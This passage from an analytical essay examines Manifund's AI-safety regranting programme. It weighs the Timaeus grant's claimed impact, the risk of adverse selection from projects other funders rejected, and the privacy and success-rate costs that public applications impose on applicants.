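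A deeper problem is that later funding doesn't measure impact. A company's share price at least reflects expected profits, but someone still has to turn Coefficient's $160 million into useful research. The funding shows that a large funder with expert staff thinks highly of the team. If Coefficient has overpaid, the overpayment makes the original regrant look better under Manifund's method.

The research itself is more direct evidence. Richardson credits Timaeus with numerous papers and with showing that its approach was worth pursuing. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, for another Manifund project, lists further papers and one planned line of work that didn't happen. But Resolution's founders wrote at its launch that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies build the most advanced models. Timaeus was one of those nonprofits, so the largest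 benefits of its work, if they come, are still in the future.

The value of the regrants also depends on what would have happened without them. When Timaeus posted its 2023 proposal on Manifund, it had already sent similar requests to SFF and Lightspeed. SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn. Richardson thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have got its later funding anyway. Timaeus co-founder Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the public regrants had played a significant role, and said they let the team start months earlier.

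Even if the $7.6 million is right, the regrants would have to account for about 68% of Timaeus's later success to cover the $5.2 million. That is hard to reconcile with Richardson's view. A head start of several months is valuable, but Manifund's calculation doesn't include an estimate of its value.

Picking the winner in hindsight is a limited problem here, because hits-based giving is supposed to work through rare successes and Manifund compares this one with the cost of all its regrants, including the failures. But a single success is weak evidence that regrantors choose better than other funders. By the same method, the $455,000 from SFF, which relies on a panel of evaluators for its main grants, would now be worth about $24 million. To compare the funders' judgment, someone would have to apply one method to every grant each of them made in 2023.

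Some of Manifund's smaller successes are better evidence of judgment. In October 2023, Becker paid the philosopher Robert Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had been unsure whether to ask for support. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long might have done all this anyway, but had no applications pending with other funders at the time. By contrast, Apollo Research had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when regrantors gave it $335,000, and Manifund calls that grant less exciting.

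The anonymous donor, D, thought the 2023 regrants were somewhat better than expected and was open to renewing the programme. This is encouraging, as D had most of the money at stake. However, Manifund itself reported D's opinion, which came from a review in September, months before the large regrantors rushed to spend what was left.

Becker still stood by most of his 2023 grants but was less sure that the model would scale. He expected a regrantor's grants to get worse faster than those of a central fund, because each regrantor hears about fewer projects and the first few look unusually strong. Only one of his eight grants came from asking people in his large network for recommendations, though he had expected that network to give him an advantage in finding opportunities.

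Manifund argues that a newcomer's first $100,000 is better spent than a professional grantmaker's last. Even if that is true, it supports adding regrantors more than giving the existing ones bigger budgets. In the 2025 cycle, Becker gave nearly two-thirds of his roughly $350,000 in grants to Lyptus and its founder, which could mean that he had found something excellent or that he had run out of other ideas.

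### Projects that others have already rejected

Regrantors can also misjudge why a promising project still needs money. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager at the LTFF, argued that if a fairly well-known project is still looking for funding, there is a decent chance that other grantmakers have rejected it, sometimes for good reasons they can't share. This is adverse selection, in which a new funder sees an attractive proposal without knowing about problems such as a failed reference check.

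Zhang gave anonymised examples, with some details changed. An academic applied to the LTFF with what looked like a new line of research on existential safety. None of the fund managers knew the field, so Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the idea was already common there. In another case, several donors told a fund manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do so, only more slowly, but the LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

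In a third example, Zhang instead described the downside of too much caution. Zhang had minor worries about an applicant and started to investigate, but another grantmaker funded the project first, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

Nobody can check these stories independently. Zhang also acknowledged that most rejections happen because a project doesn't seem worth the cost, and that grantmakers who coordinate closely may all make the same mistake. But Manifund lets more people fund projects on their own, and a bad project then needs approval from only the most optimistic of them.

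The risk of adverse selection depends on how the regrantor found the project. No one had turned Long down when Becker offered him money, so there was no hidden rejection to worry about. A project in the open call may already have gone to several funders. Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk* and wrote that it had fallen through the cracks and that there was therefore no adverse selection. Regrantors who know about a rejection and disagree with it are much safer than those who don't know about it. Becker, for example, knowingly backed two projects that he believed Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on.

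### How many bad grants is one success worth?

Chen said Zhang's examples made checking with the LTFF and others seem somewhat more worthwhile, but doubted that Manifund should spend significant resources on the problem. Chen compared grantmaking to investing in very young startups, where missing the next Facebook is worse than backing 99 failures. Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do further harm, for example by funding someone who represents AI safety badly or handles dangerous information carelessly.

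Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project has a value of +1000, four have a value of -100, and the other 95 are worth about nothing. Funding everything yields 1000 - 400 = +600. Suppose a filter stops all four harmful projects but has a probability q of rejecting the one success. Its expected value is 1000 × (1 - q), which is more than 600 only if q is below 40%. If the filter stops only half of the harm, q has to be below 20%. A committee that often rejects strange but brilliant ideas could easily do worse than funding everything.

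In the second set, two projects are worth +1000 each and three are worth -1000 each. Funding everything yields -1000, so a filter that stops all the harmful projects is now worth having even if it also stops both successes. Chen accepted that careful filtering matters a lot in a world like this, but guessed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at first.

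The examples leave out the budget. Regrantors can't fund all 100 projects, and if they picked ten at random from the first set, there would be only a 10% chance of including the success, and the expected value would be +60. So Chen's argument still depends on regrantors being good at spotting unusual successes. Regrantors could also filter projects without a committee, by asking an applicant who has turned them down and then asking that funder why. This might take an hour and would rarely make a regrantor miss a great project.

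Finding out which set is more accurate would require following a complete group of applicants for several years, including those regrantors turned down, and recording which ones other funders had already rejected. If regrants to previously rejected projects did about as well as the rest, Zhang's worry would matter less. Assessors with no stake in Manifund would have to look for harm as well as success, since grantees are unlikely to report that they sped up a dangerous technology or alienated a policymaker.

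Manifund's regrantors have backed 201 projects. At the rates in Chen's first set, about two of these would be great successes and eight would be harmful; at the rates in the second, about four and six. Chance alone could account for a difference that small, so counting good and bad outcomes wouldn't be enough to assess the regrantors' judgment. The assessment depends mainly on how bad the worst projects turn out to be.

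## What a public application costs and brings the applicant

Outsiders can argue about Manifund's grants in this much detail because nearly everything about them is public, and much of the information comes from the applicants. Anyone who answers the open call posts their name, plan and funding request on a web page, where strangers can question them and see how much they have raised so far. If a regrantor funds the project, Manifund adds the grant's size and the write-up.

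The LTFF showed outsiders much less. It didn't publish applications or its reasons for rejecting them, and it kept some grants private. Open Philanthropy also keeps applications private. It has a public grants database, but according to Manifund's bulletin, Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution was still missing from it in November 2026. A private application may still reach more than one funder. In a call for proposals from Coefficient's global health programme, Deena Mousa told applicants that, unless they objected, the programme might pass promising proposals it couldn't support to other funders.

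### Sensitive details and rare names

Gooen raised the privacy problem in the comments on Manifund's launch post. One request on the new site involved medical expenses, and Gooen thought only donors should eventually see information like that. Chen disagreed, but admitted this was an unusual view, and wrote that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private except dangerous information such as how to build bombs. Chen believed openness had been very good for Manifold and was copying the approach at Manifund, but saw perhaps a 30% chance of changing course within a year, depending on feedback. More than three years later, Manifund still describes itself as a platform where everything is public.

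Manifold is a weak precedent because a company that publishes its own plans has chosen to take the risk, and its founders get the benefits. Someone who needs help with medical bills has less choice.

Chen's better argument was that Manifund was one small funder among many. Its launch post advised people with sensitive projects to try the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy instead. That advice was sensible in 2023, but it only works if those funders have money for small grants. The LTFF's recorded giving fell from $5-6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, when donations through Manifund totaled about $6 million. Applicants have more alternatives again now that BlueDot has given away over $9 million, nearly all of it in 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund has opened.

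Another commenter on the launch post pointed out that people with rare names have more reason not to apply, whatever the quality of their projects, because an employer who searches for their name will easily find the application. An employer who searches for "John Smith" will probably never find his. The commenter thought Manifund could make applicants harder to find through a search engine while staying open to the communities it serves. One way would be to show full names only to people who log in.

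Applicants can expose a lot of personal information for a small grant. The title of one $502 grant in Manifund's index gives a person's full name, the conference they were going to and the country they were travelling from.

A 2026 grant round that Manifund helped with was less strict about disclosure. It ran on grantmaking.ai, a new site for AI safety funding that Chen advised and whose grants Manifund paid out. Matt Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, announced that applications would be mostly public but that applicants could keep certain sensitive details private. This is close to what Gooen had wanted, and Manifund's main site could probably offer it too. The main site has already made an exception for Epoch AI, whose $200,000 benchmark proposal gave very little detail. But Epoch was well known and had a regrantor's support, and an unknown applicant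 who gave as little detail would probably get no funding.

### Criticism and failure in public

Applicants may also have to read strangers' opinions of them. In its first weekly funding report in 2023, Manifund listed some proposals that still needed money, and Chen praised one applicant's record in glowing terms. A commenter who liked the applicant called this hagiography, doubted that Chen knew much about part of the record, and didn't accept that starting an online fundraiser was evidence of future success. When someone else called the comment needlessly aggressive, the commenter replied that the report was partly a request for money, and that such requests shouldn't be one-sided. Another reader said hype made them less likely to donate, because they might not have time to check how much of it was true.

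Then the applicant joined in. They weren't offended, and thought it was important to question this sort of praise when money was at stake. But they also ended up publicly discussing how much their previous work had achieved.

This probably went about as well as such an exchange can. The applicant was gracious, and Chen put some regranting money into the project that year. Still, the applicant had to answer for praise that Chen had written. A grant committee would probably have discussed the same doubts in private, which would have spared the applicant some embarrassment but given them no chance to reply.

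A public application can also let everyone see that a project has failed to attract money. Chen's Forum post *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* showed how much each of five small projects had raised, and one had received none of the $6,400 it wanted. Chen admitted to knowing little about the merits of that research and recommended it because of the person overseeing it.

A later funder who finds the page of an unfunded proposal may wonder what was wrong with the project, even if nothing was. Regrantors don't have to read every proposal or explain why they passed, so a proposal that nobody read can look the same as one that several experts read and disliked.

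### Why the LTFF kept rejections private

Zhang, the LTFF fund manager who warned about adverse selection, also explained why the fund didn't publish its reasons for rejecting applicants. Some of those reasons rested on private information. Writing them up would take time, might provoke anger, and could look like "punching down". The LTFF also considered its choices highly subjective and worried that other funders would copy a published rejection without thinking it through. Sharing negative information might also deter promising people from applying.

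These are good reasons not to publish a list of rejections with explanations, but Manifund doesn't publish one either. Regrantors explain the grants they make and can stay silent about the rest, so they avoid most of the work and anger that explaining rejections would bring. It is harder to keep regrantors from copying each other, because everyone can see who has given what. When Hubinger funded Timaeus, other regrantors followed. Following the first funder helps if that person's judgment is good, but regrantors may also follow someone who is wrong.

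A commenter on the grantmaking.ai announcement similarly worried that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on names they recognised. They suggested collecting people's views privately first, then seeing how they changed after the discussion. Brooks agreed, and said the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but had decided against it for that round.

The LTFF used to publish more about its grants. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, stopped requiring detailed public reports because the fund was overwhelmed with applications. She hoped that fund managers would write up their grants anyway, but later thought it should have been obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. She also pushed the fund to drop its rule that every grant had to be public. Bergal saw this as a trade-off between helping others learn from the fund's decisions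 and making more good grants, and she preferred the second. She believed the change had brought in better opportunities, but gave no figures.

If Bergal was right, Manifund never hears from some of the people it would most like to fund. Nobody can count these people, so the problem is easy to overlook. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* says that those who do apply may have needs or background information that would help a funder decide, but that Manifund gives them no private way to share it.

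### Who reads the proposals?

Manifund also doesn't guarantee that anyone with money will look at a proposal. plex complained about this in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, writing that at other funds, someone able to fund the application will evaluate it. According to plex, Manifund didn't make clear to applicants that this might not happen, or give them statistics on how hard it was to get funded.

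Chen asked whether Manifund was overpromising, or only seemed to be because funders like Open Philanthropy and SFF don't show their unfunded applications. Chen thought the bar for significant funding was about the same as elsewhere, and that the homepage gave a good idea of how hard it was to get funded. plex looked at the homepage and estimated that two-thirds of the open proposals were unfunded. This was better than plex had expected, though some projects had received only partial or trivial funding. Closed proposals would be a better guide, as plex acknowledged, because open ones may still find a donor.

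Chen's answer was mostly about how good a project has to be, but a regrantor's standards don't matter if no regrantor opens the proposal. Manifund found in its own review of 2023 that regrantors generally preferred to spend their budgets on projects they had initiated, which supports plex's point. Some people did get funding through the open call, and Chen spent half of a regranting budget on proposals from it.

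plex suggested that Manifund publish the share of projects that get funded, and explain on the application page how proposals reach people with budgets. plex also proposed a weekly digest for regrantors. Each would describe what they wanted to fund, and a language model would pick out a few matching proposals.

Other funders have published success rates without identifying unsuccessful applicants. The LTFF gave rough figures for 2023 in a Forum comment, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports the rates for that blog's grant programme. Manifund's bulletin gives them for grantmaking.ai.

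| Programme | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2023 | About 911 | 196 | 22% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% |
| Manifund open call, 2023 | 150 | At most 54 | At most 36% |

The last row gives only an upper limit. The 54 grants funded through Manifund's site in 2023 include some that regrantors initiated, so the true rate for the open call was probably well below 36%. The programmes also attract different applicants, so it is hard to say which is the most generous.

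Even a rough success rate can affect who applies. One person who was considering the LTFF said they would have guessed a rate ten times lower. Manifund reports about 167 funded projects for the first ten months of 2026, but not how many people applied. Manifund could easily count the applicants, and so could an outsider with enough time, since the proposals are public. It could also show how many regrantors had opened each proposal, so that unsuccessful applicants would know whether anyone had considered their project.

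Reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 applications, but at least 58 of those projects got no money from the round. Their applicants may still be able to show the endorsement to another funder.

Funders other than regrantors may now also read a Manifund proposal. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka announced in July 2026, imports applications from Manifund and expected to give away about $45 million in its first round. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no open application process, but it made 28 grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. In its bulletin, Manifund advises people seeking money from that fund to consider posting a proposal on the site.

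### The work of applying

A short public proposal can save an applicant time, as with the 2024 review of AI safety research that Open Philanthropy found through Chen's Forum post. Gavin Leech proposed the review and asked for between $8,000 and about $17,600. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy commented that the review would have been eligible for one of its own calls for proposals, and worried that some potential applicants didn't know how broad the call was.

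Chen replied that this hadn't been obvious. Open Philanthropy seemed to prefer projects of $100,000 or more, the form looked like it would take between three hours and two days, and a decision might take three months. Putz answered that the team made many grants below $100,000, and that Leech could have filled in the form in much less than two days and would probably have heard back well within three months. But Putz agreed that the form would take most people longer than Leech's Manifund description and was slightly long for such a small project.

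Long forms matter most when the sums are small. Suppose an applicant wants $5,000 and has a one in five chance of getting it, so applying is worth $1,000 on average. That comes to about $330 an hour if the form takes three hours, but about $60 an hour if it takes two eight-hour days, and someone with other work may not bother at that rate.

Manifund no longer has much of an advantage in how long an application takes. BlueDot's Rapid Grants application takes about 15 minutes, and applications for its larger grants take about 45. A public applicant may also spend time answering comments, but one public proposal can reach many funders. According to Richardson's figures, Leech eventually raised $26,000, with $9,000 from two regrantors, $12,000 from other donors on the site and $5,000 from Open Philanthropy. This was more than Leech had asked for, and the surplus went towards the next year's edition.

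### Accounts from grantees

Hoogland credits the public regrants with helping Timaeus raise money later, saying other funders could easily see who was backing the group and why. Brian Wang, who wanted to develop broad-spectrum antivirals, discussed the proposal with Becker in the comments and called the experience "a breath of fresh air". Kidd told Manifund that someone had got in touch about funding MATS after seeing its page.

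Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, thanked Manifund's team and two regrantors for "taking a chance" on its coverage of China and AI. The regrantors had given $37,000, more than the newsletter's previous annual budget of $35,000. A private funder could have earned the same thanks, but the other three describe benefits that came from the process being public.

All four received funding, and their remarks appeared in or under Manifund's own reviews. Kidd was also a regrantor. No applicant who failed to raise money seems to have published an account. Complaining would draw attention to the failure and might annoy future funders. plex knows something of what applicants go through, but writes as an adviser. Manifund could anonymously survey its unfunded applicants, asking whether they got useful comments and whether an employer or another funder had ever mentioned their application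 page.
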